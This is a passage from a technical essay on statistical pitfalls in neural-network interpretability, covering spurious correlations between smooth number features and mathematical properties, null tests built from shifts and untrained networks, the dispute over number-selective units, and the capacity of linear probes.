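| 0.5 | 600 | 0.08 |
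| 0.9 | 105 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 0.995 | 5 | 0.88 |

With a = b = 0.99, about 86% of unrelated pairs would exceed the naive threshold of 0.06, and about two thirds would exceed 0.15, the Bonferroni threshold for all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not solve the problem, because the p-values it uses are already wrong. With the correct effective sample size of 10, the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.98.

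The formula is only a rough guide. Small errors in a and b can change the result a lot, as the last two rows show. A trend also leaves fewer effective observations than a first-order series. If the property rises in a straight line and the feature has a = 0.99, the variance formula gives about 7 effective observations instead of 10.

The third reason matters most for number embeddings, which mix slow and fast variation. Suppose half of a feature's variance is slow drift with an autocorrelation of 0.99, and the other half is noise that is independent from one integer to the next. The feature's lag-one autocorrelation is then only about 0.5. Entering a = 0.5 and b = 0.99 into the formula gives 338 effective observations, but summing the actual autocorrelations gives about 20. A feature that looks jagged can therefore still contain enough drift to produce a spurious match.

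### Precedents in economics and neuroscience

Yule called such matches "nonsense correlations" in 1926 and gave the example of a correlation between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England, as Harris (2020) recounts in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*. Granger and Newbold took up the problem for economic data in *Spurious regressions in econometrics* (1974). Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) warn in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* that spurious relationships are also a serious problem in analyses of many series at once.

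The closest parallel to a feature search is in neuroscience, where researchers compare many neurons with a chosen variable. Many studies had reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent "action values", the rewards an animal expects from each available action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed random walks and compared these rates with action values from unrelated simulated experiments. The standard analysis classified 42% of the neurons as action-value neurons, although chance should have produced about 10% (two tests at the 5% level).

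When applied to real recordings that had nothing to do with the simulated task, the same analysis classified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats as "action-value neurons". These shares are comparable to those reported for the striatum.

Doubling the number of blocks in the simulated task did not reduce the share of false matches, and for random walks econometric theory predicts that this share rises with the length of the series. A random walk keeps wandering further, so extending it adds few independent movements, while the naive threshold keeps falling. The same would happen to a feature that drifts over the whole number line. If the drift has a fixed scale of about 100 integers, a longer range does help, but with a = b = 0.99, 10,000 integers give 100 effective observations.

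Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, correlated the firing of 40,010 neurons with the price of Bitcoin at the time of each recording. About 70% of the neurons correlated significantly at p < 0.05, and 35% still did after a Bonferroni correction. When he filtered the slow trends out of cryptocurrency prices, the number of matches dropped sharply.

### Smooth and irregular properties

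Meijer also correlated the neurons with a column of random numbers, and only 4.9% of the neurons passed. The neurons drifted as much as before, but the random numbers did not drift. As the variance formula implies, the ordinary p-value fails badly only when both columns vary slowly.

Some mathematical properties, such as the logarithm, the square root and the digit count, vary slowly. Over the integers from 1 to 1,000, their lag-one autocorrelations are 0.98, 0.995 and 0.97, so a search for any of them will find many smooth features that have no particular connection to it.

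Primality, by contrast, has a lag-one autocorrelation of about −0.2 over the same range, because 2 and 3 are the only neighbouring primes. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, from 25 in the first hundred to 14 in the tenth, but this trend is weak. A feature that is constant within each block of a hundred integers cannot correlate with primality at more than 0.09. A feature that follows the logarithm exactly reaches −0.10, which would be significant in a single test but is well short of the magnitude of 0.15 needed in a search of GPT-2 Small. A strong match to primality therefore needs another explanation, such as parity or last digits.

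### Nulls that keep the curves smooth

Shuffling labels, in the maximum-statistic test or elsewhere, does not fix the problem for smooth properties, because a shuffled logarithm is no longer smooth. It jumps up and down between neighbours and rarely lines up with a slow feature, so the real logarithm looks exceptional by comparison. Meijer compared several nulls on his data:

| Method | Neurons that pass at 5% |
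|---|---:|
| Ordinary test, Bitcoin price | 70.5% |
| Shuffled prices | 41.5% |
| Price curves from other dates | 5.6% |
| Linear shift | 4.2% |

Multiple-comparison corrections work once the null is right. With either of the last two nulls, correcting for the false discovery rate removed nearly all the remaining matches.

A circular shift moves every value along by the same number of places and puts the values that fall off the end back at the beginning. This preserves a curve's smoothness except where the original last value meets the first. A shifted logarithm rises, drops abruptly, and rises again, and no smooth feature follows that drop. Shifting a straight line halfway round lowers its correlation with the original from 1 to −0.5. Any feature that rises steadily, for whatever reason, will therefore match the real logarithm better than nearly all the shifted copies. In Harris's simulations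 of slowly drifting neurons, circular shifts produced far more false positives than linear shifts did.

Block shuffles cut the range into blocks of, say, 100 consecutive integers and rearrange the blocks. This preserves the similarity of neighbours within a block, and a block length divisible by 10 also keeps the last digits in place. The method works if the feature and the property both vary on scales much shorter than a block. It fails for a logarithm in the same way as a circular shift, because the rearranged blocks no longer rise steadily.

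Phase randomization splits a curve into waves of different frequencies, keeps the strength of each wave, moves each one sideways by a random amount, and adds them together again. The result has the same mix of slow and fast variation as the original. However, the waves all repeat after N integers, so every randomized curve ends close to where it began, and none can rise steadily from 1 to 1,000. The jump between the original's two ends also reappears as extra fast variation spread over the whole curve. Harris found that this method, too, inflated false positives much more than the linear shift.

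The linear shift avoids the cliff by discarding data. For example, a researcher could correlate the logarithm on the integers from 101 to 900 with the feature on the same integers, then with the feature on 1 to 800, 2 to 801, and so on up to 201 to 1,000. The match counts only if the correlation at the correct alignment is stronger than nearly all the shifted ones. Harris proved that a conservative version of the test keeps its stated error rate if one of the two series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour is the same throughout. In his simulations, the test produced false positives in under 3% of cases at a stated rate of 5%, and detected a real link to a smooth variable 89% of the time.

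Stationarity is doubtful for number features. Even so, the simplest trend, a feature that rises in a straight line, never passes the test, because its correlation with the logarithm is the same at every shift. But the test has low power. The logarithm from 101 to 900 keeps nearly the same shape after a shift of a few places, so a little noise in a truly logarithmic feature can move the best alignment away from zero.

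The researcher can also simulate smooth curves. This involves measuring how fast the feature's autocorrelation decays, generating a thousand random curves with the same decay, and correlating each one with the logarithm. The feature passes if its own correlation is larger in absolute value than 95% of the simulated correlations. For a full search, simulating the property works better. The simulated curves replace the shuffled labels in the maximum-statistic test, which leaves the relations among the features intact.

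Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used a similar idea that requires no simulation. They required a neuron to match the action values from its own session better than those from other sessions. In recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, this reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%, at a significance level of 1%. The test also had less power, detecting 29% of simulated neurons that did represent action values, compared with 42% for the standard analysis.

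The main weakness of simulated curves is the estimate of smoothness. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein warn that estimates of slow autocorrelation are substantially biased when the series is only a few hundred trials long, and a search over 1,000 integers has much the same problem. It is safer to simulate curves that are too smooth than too rough, and to check whether the match holds under several smoothness settings.

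Removing the smoothness beforehand is less reliable. Harris predicted each value from the previous one and analysed only what was left over, but the ordinary test still gave too many false positives. For a logarithm, this approach would also discard most of the property, because the logarithms of neighbouring integers barely differ after the first few dozen. Randomly chosen held-out integers don't help either, because their neighbours were used in the search.

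Neuroscientists have a better remedy, but it does not carry over to mathematical properties. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* recommends that experimenters set the variable of interest at random, so that they can get a valid null by redrawing it with the same rule. A researcher cannot do this with the logarithm of 500, because its value is fixed. Presenting the numbers to the model in random order does not help either, because the drift runs along the number line, not along the order of the inputs.

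### Waves from principal component analysis

Smoothness can also mislead a researcher who looks at the data before testing any property. Principal components of smooth data tend to look like waves, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

This happens because the first component has to capture as much variation as possible. When neighbours vary together, the largest shared variation is a slow change from one end of the range to the other. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first, so it goes up and comes back down. Each later component has to change direction more often. If the similarity between two points depends only on the distance between them, the components correspond to the waves of a Fourier transform, as Park (2024) showed for lattices in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*.

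Random walks make this exact. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives the position of a long random walk along its kth principal component after t of n steps. It is proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).$$

A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula very closely. Plotting one component against another produces a Lissajous curve, a smooth looping figure traced by two oscillations at right angles.

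If the steps of the walk are the integers from 1 to 1,000, the first component is half a wave that falls steadily from one end to the other. Its correlation, in absolute value, is 0.99 with n and 0.84 with log n. Principal component analysis would therefore find a convincing "magnitude direction" in the walk, even though the walk contains no information about the numbers except their order. Finding such a direction in a model's embeddings is weak evidence that the model represents anything about the numbers' magnitude beyond their order.

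Waves can also come from bumps. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped curve z(t), each slightly shifted in time. For a small shift τ, the response of neuron i is approximately

$$y_i(t) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i \tau_i z'(t),$$

where aᵢ is the strength of its response and z′ is the slope of the bump. The population therefore appears to have a second component shaped like the slope, which is positive on one side of the bump and negative on the other. Teplica's neuron with its preference for numbers below 30 and between 90 and 140 suggests how this could arise in a language model. A collection of neurons with bumps at different places on the number line could produce wave-shaped components without any neuron computing a wave.

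Shinn gave a general account of the effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), showing that smooth signals and shifted copies of one signal both produce oscillating components. Dyer and Kording's commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), points out that very different datasets can therefore have similar components, which makes it hard to infer what produced the components.

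Smoothness does not explain every wave. In the random-walk formula, component k has a period of 2n/k integers, so the slowest waves come first. For Teplica's 362 integers, the formula puts a period of 10 at about the 72nd component, but Teplica found it in the first ten. A real dependence on the last digit could explain these short waves.

The right comparison for wave-shaped components is a set of simulated vectors that vary as smoothly from one number to the next as the embeddings do. Kadlčík and colleagues used two other controls when they trained a wave-based probe, a small model that predicts an integer from its embedding. The probe was nearly perfect on most of the models and had zero accuracy on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers. This shows that the probe can't recover numbers from just any vectors. But neither control keeps neighbouring vectors similar,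 so neither shows how well the probe would do on vectors that vary smoothly but are otherwise random.

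## Untrained networks as the comparison

A computational null replaces the network, whereas the nulls so far keep it and replace the labels or the property with something random. The researcher repeats the whole search on a network that lacks the mechanism in question, usually the same architecture with random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if it contains equally good prime detectors, the detectors in the trained network are not evidence that it learned about primes during training.

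### How the test works

The researcher first chooses a statistic T that sums up the search, such as the largest absolute correlation between any neuron and the prime labels. They compute it for the trained network and for B random networks, each with its own random weights. The p-value, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines it, is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

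The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the B + 1 networks. If training had made no relevant difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among them. If three of 99 random networks contain a neuron that matches primality at least as well as the trained network's best neuron, then p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04.

As with shuffled labels, the smallest possible p-value with B random networks is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. The test keeps its stated error rate for any B, so a researcher who only needs p < 0.05 can use 20 networks.

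T has to describe the whole search because neurons in different networks do not correspond. Neuron 500 in a random copy is no more closely related to neuron 500 in the trained network than any other neuron is. Since every T is the best score from the same number of neurons, the test accounts for the size of the search, as the maximum-statistic test does. The researcher also has to search each random copy the same way as the trained network, including trying the same transformations and picking the best layer if they did so originally.

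### What each comparison preserves

Full randomisation is only one option. The table lists the main alternatives, most of which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

| Comparison | What it preserves | What a better result for the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and tokenizer | Training contributed to the match |
| Embeddings kept, later layers random | Learned token vectors | Training of the later layers contributed |
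| One block re-initialised | All other weights | That block contributed |
| Random rotation of the activations | Distances and angles within the layer | Single neurons match better than arbitrary directions |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The feature and the labels are related |
| Early checkpoint | Architecture and part of the training | The match developed later in training |

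A random rotation multiplies every activation vector h by the same orthogonal matrix Q, which mixes the neurons but leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. It is useless as a null for most linear probes because, for any direction w, the rotated layer has a direction Qw with the same projection, (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. The rotation does test whether individual neurons stand out, since each coordinate of Qh is an arbitrary mixture of the original neurons. It also preserves slow variation along the number line, because a mixture of slowly varying features usually varies slowly too.

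Full randomisation can destroy the smooth variation in features between neighbouring numbers. In a model with whole-number tokens, the random embeddings of 500 and 501 are unrelated vectors, so the random network's features change erratically from one number to the next. A smooth feature of the trained network will then seem to match the logarithm exceptionally well, just as it does when the labels are shuffled. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers reduces the problem, because the random layers receive smoothly varying inputs.

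Early checkpoints help show when in training a match appeared. For instance, if a supposed prime detector is present before the model can tell primes from other numbers, that ability can't explain the detector. However, checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so they aren't the independent draws that the p-value requires.

### The dispute over number neurons

A dispute about counting dots shows how much a conclusion can depend on comparison with an untrained network, and how easily researchers can misread that comparison. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They then showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots and looked for units that responded to the number of dots.

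More dots usually cover more of the picture, so the experiment used three types of image. In one, the dots had random sizes and spacing. In another, their total area and density were the same for every number. In the third, items of various shapes filled the same overall outline. There were seven images for each combination of type and number, and 16 numbers, which made 336 images in total.

Nasr and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance to test each unit for an effect of number, an effect of image type, and an interaction between the two, meaning that the effect of number depends on the image type. They called a unit number-selective if the effect of number was significant at p < 0.01 and the other two effects were not. In the final layer, 3,601 of the 37,632 units (9.6%) were number-selective.

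Like neurons recorded in monkeys, each of these units responded most to one preferred number and less to numbers further away. A small network that received only their activations learned to judge whether two images contained the same number of dots. It was right on 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Nasr and colleagues concluded that number detectors emerge spontaneously in a network trained only to recognise objects.

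*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) applied the same analysis to the same architecture with random weights. In this untrained network, 12.8% of the units were number-selective, more than in the trained one, and their response curves looked similar. When Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis on a trained network using more images, the share of selective units fell to about 2% at 20 images per combination and to zero at 80. They concluded that the original study had used too few images for so many units. The meta-review from NeurIPS, which published the paper, accepted that the original analysis was flawed.

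The result for the random network is strong evidence that these units do not require training on objects. But too few images and too many units do not explain why so many units qualified. A unit with no relation to number would pass the number test 1% of the time, so at most about 376 of the 37,632 units would qualify by chance. In the random network, about 4,800 did, or 12.8%. A larger layer would not raise the share that pass by chance. The exact rate could differ from 1% because the activations are unlikely to be normally distributed, but an error large enough to produce 12.8% would be surprising.

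One NeurIPS review of *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out that the study did not correct for multiple comparisons, and estimated that 1% of the units identified as selective were false positives. But the 1% rate applies to all the units tested, so up to a tenth of the 3,601 selective units could be chance matches. This is worth correcting, but chance would still not explain most of the selective units.

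Chance cannot explain why the share fell to zero either. A test at the 1% level produces 1% false positives however many images it uses, and real effects of number become easier to detect with more images. The share can therefore reach zero only if units fail the other two conditions.

These conditions require the effects of image type and the interaction to be non-significant, which becomes harder as the number of images grows. Suppose image type slightly changes a unit's average response, with a variance one hundredth of the random variance between images. The test detects this effect about 16% of the time with seven images per combination, 59% of the time with 20, and almost always with 80. A unit that responds strongly to number and very slightly to image type would therefore usually pass with seven images per combination and fail with 80.

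Comparing effect sizes would be better, for example by requiring number to explain at least ten times as much of a unit's variation as image type does. The same reviewer complained that Zhang and Wu reported no effect sizes.

Zhang and Wu also trained the architecture to classify images by the number of dots. In that network, 68.4% of the units were number-selective, and about 60% still were at 100 images per combination, so units can meet the criterion even in a large experiment. But they trained this network on all three image types with number as the only label, which directly favored responses that don't vary with image type. The network trained on photographs had no such training, so its failure at 80 images shows that its units' responses depend at least slightly on image type. Those units may still respond to number.

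### Number tuning without training

Later researchers treated the random network's number-selective units as real. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) started with a trained copy of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and randomly permuted the weights within each convolutional layer. This kept each layer's weights but destroyed their arrangement. Number-selective units still appeared. The group published a full paper, *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, in 2021. According to KAIST, the group's university, the findings suggest that innate cognitive functions can emerge from the statistical complexity of layered, one-directional wiring, without learning.

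The group's explanation starts with units whose activity rises steadily with the number of dots and others whose activity falls. Adding the two can produce a peak in between. For example, √n rises with n and √(31 − n) falls, and their sum is largest at 15.5. Doubling the weight on √n moves the peak to about 25. Random weights combine the rising and falling units in many different proportions, which produces many different preferred numbers.

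A response that rises steadily with the number of dots in an image is easy to produce. If the total area of the dots is fixed, four times as many dots still have twice the total length of outline. A filter that responds to edges therefore carries information about number even in images that control for area. The random network's tuning to number is real, but it may come from edges in the images.

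*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a follow-up to the 2019 study, also found many number-selective units in its network before training. Their preferred numbers clustered at the extremes, and their average responses varied more than after training. This suggests that training refines number tuning but is not needed to create it. The difference in clustering is one of degree, since 1,243 of the 3,601 selective units (35%) in the trained 2019 network also preferred an extreme, either 1 or 30.

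The result of the comparison also depends on the images. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compared trained and untrained versions of AlexNet on photographs and found that the coding of number depended on experience. The paper suggests that this coding may come from separating objects from their background, which is easy in dot pictures. A random network that matches a trained one on simple images may therefore do worse on harder ones.

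### Random language models

In the random-BERT demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment of the film-review sentences better than chance. The paper warns that a correction for multiple comparisons cannot fix cases where an effect is large relative to chance but no larger than in a random network.

It tests three such cases with 100 random networks each. The first uses sentiment probes trained on 1,000 sentences. The probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better than the probes on random copies at any layer. A random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" may be enough to predict sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over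 the random copies grew in the later layers and a non-significant difference can still be real.

For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers of the trained BERT were significantly better than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than against a baseline that always guesses the most common label. According to the paper, much of the part-of-speech information is already present in the token embeddings and remains after a pass through random layers.

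The last case is the closest to a search for magnitude. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The comparison networks kept the trained embeddings but had random layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones and ended about 25 standard deviations above them.

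That figure makes the contribution of the trained layers sound larger than it is. The standard deviation measures the spread among random networks, so if they all score nearly the same, a modest gain can amount to 25 standard deviations. Most of the geographical information that the probes detected was already in the embeddings. A researcher who finds a logarithm direction in a late layer should therefore report how well the embeddings do on their own and how much the later layers add.

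### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Random networks can also produce latents that are easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used that description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

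In the largest model, descriptions of latents from the trained and randomised networks scored about equally well. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the study gave the trained network a fresh random vector each time a token occurred. Descriptions of the resulting latents scored near chance, so scores do fall when there is nothing to describe.

The trained and randomised networks did differ in how many tokens their latents responded to. In the trained networks, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the randomised networks, most latents stayed tied to one token or a few. A latent that is active only on "7" has a simple, accurate description, yet it correlates with primality at 0.41 on the integers from 1 to 10 and at 0.07 on the integers from 1 to 1,000.

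Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve sparse structure in their input. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a long vector with few nonzero entries and each column of D is the direction for one entry. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an autoencoder may still be able to recover its nonzero entries. In toy experiments, random networks also appeared to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues do not settle which effect matters more.

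It also does not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks. It cites earlier work on chess models, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The Pythia results show that a high average description score does not prove that the latents reflect learned computation.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction. They either froze one of these at its random starting values or limited how far the decoder's directions could move. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with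 0.72 for predicting concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for targeted edits to the model.

In the decoder with limited movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In Gemma-2-2B, where activation vectors have 2,304 coordinates, such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its start. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. This decoder is therefore less random than it sounds, and its good scores could reflect a good deal of learning.

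A synthetic experiment in the same paper is more worrying for someone searching for a rare property. The data came from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of these directions, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most frequent directions. If the same holds for language models, failing to find a latent for perfect cubes is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent them.

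Proper p-values take a lot of compute for autoencoders because each random network needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues report about 12 hours of training per autoencoder on one GPU, so 100 random comparisons would take 50 days. Three comparisons would take only 36 hours, but they cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

### What the comparison leaves open

A match can be real even if it does no better than matches found in a random network. For example, a random network with 36,864 neurons might read one digit at a time, with each neuron's value at the end of a numeral depending only on the last digit. Each neuron then has ten random values, one per digit, and a 2/252 chance of separating the even digits from the odd ones. We would expect about 293 neurons to do this perfectly, with an average correlation of about 0.8 with parity. These neurons would pass any test on fresh integers,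 but they match parity because of the way the numbers are written, in which the last digit determines parity.

Images contain similar structure. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* cites work in which a random convolutional network restored corrupted images without training. This implies that the architecture alone carries information about the low-level statistics of natural images.

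Zhou, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Recognition ability of untrained neural networks to symbolic numbers*, showed handwritten digits to a random network whose units communicate in pulses. The network could distinguish the digits, and more than half of its units preferred 0 or 5. But its response curves lacked two signs of a number sense, in which numbers are harder to tell apart when they are larger or closer together. The units probably responded to the digits' shapes, so calling one "selective for 5" would misleadingly suggest that it responds to the quantity five.

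Beating a random network doesn't identify which property the trained network learned. Suppose a model with whole-number tokens has learned a perfect parity neuron and nothing about primes. On the integers from 1 to 1,000, that neuron's correlation with primality is 0.44 in absolute value, while the best of 36,864 neurons in a fully random copy would typically reach about 0.14. A search for prime detectors would therefore give the smallest p-value that B allows, even though the neuron responds identically to 7, which is prime, and 9, which is not.

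*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the researcher has not corrected for multiple comparisons.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for example a straight line fitted to a neuron that responds only to numbers between 90 and 140.
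- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the prime powers and the deficient numbers below 10.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher shows that a probe can read primality from the activations, then claims that the network computes it.

According to the paper, standard statistics handles estimation error, and computational nulls handle much of the mismatch. Non-identifiability remains, because a comparison with random networks doesn't help choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network.

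The paper also responds to several alternative views. Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems, but the paper argues that many of the improvements so far, including random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced case by case. Realists, who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation does not always identify a single one, because several equally simple explanations may fit. Purely descriptive statistics are enough to support claims about correlation but not claims about what a component does. Researchers who judge explanations by their usefulness still need a null, because a benchmark without one can give a good score to an explanation of a random network.

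The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them. Looking through 36,864 neurons for a possible prime detector is exploratory, so a researcher can reasonably start without random networks. The exemption ends once they present the best neuron as evidence that the model has learned about primes. The comparison requires no training for a search over neurons, so limited compute is rarely a good reason to leave it out.

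## Probes that can fit any labels

A model may represent a property along a direction that doesn't coincide with any single neuron. Researchers look for such directions with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum w·h of the coordinates of an activation vector h, adds a constant b, and predicts, for example, "prime" if the result is positive. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. This in effect compares the labels with every direction, so there is no finite number of tests to correct for. The risk of a spurious match depends on how many different labellings of the same inputs a probe could fit.

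### How many labellings a probe can fit

On a flat sheet, a straight line can separate three points under any labelling, provided they don't all lie on one line. With four points, it can produce only 14 of the 16 labellings. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the general count. For N points with d coordinates each, a linear probe can perfectly fit

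$$L(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

labellings. The points have to be in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three).

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that fits the existing labels can pass through the new point, nudging it slightly puts the point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1). For four points in a plane, that is 8 + 6 = 14.

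When N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, the number of possible labellings. With 4,096 coordinates, a common size for language models, a probe can therefore perfectly fit the prime labels of 1,000 integers or the results of 1,000 coin flips. Numerical properties have the same problem. A thousand equations with 4,097 unknown weights have a solution for any list of target values, so a regression reaches R² = 1 (it explains all the variation) whether the targets are logarithms or random numbers.

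Reducing the number of coordinates doesn't stop a probe from fitting arbitrary labels until there are fewer than about half as many coordinates as integers. For 1,000 integers, a probe can fit 99.9% of all labellings with 549 coordinates, half of them with 499, and 0.1% with 449. GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates, which is enough to fit almost any labelling.

Cover also considered whether the fitted labels determine the label of a new point. They never do when there are no more points than coordinates, because some hyperplanes that fit the training labels put the new point on one side and others put it on the other. After training on 1,000 integers with 4,096 coordinates, the prediction for 1,009 depends on how the training procedure chooses among the perfect fits. With random labels, it would take about 45,000 training integers to reduce the share of new points with undetermined labels to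 10%.

### Testing on a held-out range

A perfect fit to the training integers is not evidence that the model represents the property, so the probe has to be tested on integers it wasn't trained on. Most researchers use cross-validation, in which they divide the integers into folds at random, train on all but one fold, test on the remaining one, and repeat until every fold has been tested on. Fu and colleagues used 10 folds, and Kadlčík and colleagues used 20.

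When 1,000 integers are split into ten random folds, 99% of the test integers have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, and 81% have both. Neighbours often have similar vectors, so a probe can estimate the logarithm of 500 from what it learned about 499 and 501. Kadlčík and colleagues' best probe contained a fixed code of sines and cosines for every integer, so it could also identify an integer that was missing from its training set. Its nearly perfect accuracy shows that the vectors place a missing integer correctly among its neighbours, but not whether the probe could also place a missing block of 100 integers.

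The researcher can answer that question with a held-out range, for example by removing the integers from 601 to 800 before doing anything else, then testing the finished probe on them once. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle to text by leaving entire types of scenario out of training. It also retrains its probes on shuffled labels to check that their accuracy disappears.

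For parity, random folds do less harm, because both neighbours of an integer have the opposite parity. A held-out range doesn't remove confounders that continue into it. For example, a probe that reads the last digit works equally well from 601 to 800. Failure on a held-out range is also ambiguous, because if the range lies beyond all the training integers, slow drift in the vectors can make the constant b wrong even though the direction w is still right. Holding out a block inside the training range reduces this problem.

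A probe can succeed even on new inputs without the network having learned the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that with enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input. They fed pairs of hidden coordinates through fixed random waves and then through a small network. With about 100 features, a probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained.

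They propose also predicting the features from the property. With 1,024 features, the two coordinates explained 99% of the variation in the features of a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% for one trained without the penalty, and about 20% for the random network. A low score shows that the property doesn't dominate the features, but the property may still be present. For number embeddings, we should expect low scores for most properties, because the same vector has to encode so many of them.

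### Regularisation and random labels

Regularisation restricts the probe during training, usually by penalising large weights. Coin-flip labels often differ between integers with similar vectors, and separating similar vectors takes large weights, so the penalty makes these labels harder to fit. But it also biases the probe towards directions along which the vectors vary a lot, and a strong penalty can make the probe miss a property that the model stores along a direction with little variation. The researcher therefore has to tune the penalty, using integers outside both the training set and the held-out range.

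Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well such restrictions work. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same probes to predict it. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang called predicting the random tags a control task, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

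| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, as did suitable penalties on the weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not. A linear probe of a yes/no property can't be shrunk because it has only one weight vector.

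Control tasks are less useful for number embeddings. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on random labels only for words it saw in training. If each integer has one vector and the test integers are new, even a flexible probe will score at chance on random labels, so subtracting that score adds nothing to an ordinary baseline. The control task becomes useful when the researcher records the model's representation of 347 in many sentences and splits those sentences between the training and test sets. A probe can then memorise that 347 is prime, and the control task measures how much it memorises. It is simpler to keep all the sentences containing 347 in the same set.

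Two later papers question what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task for every word it has seen, so a high score doesn't imply a complex probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used a random model instead of a trained one, so the score depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

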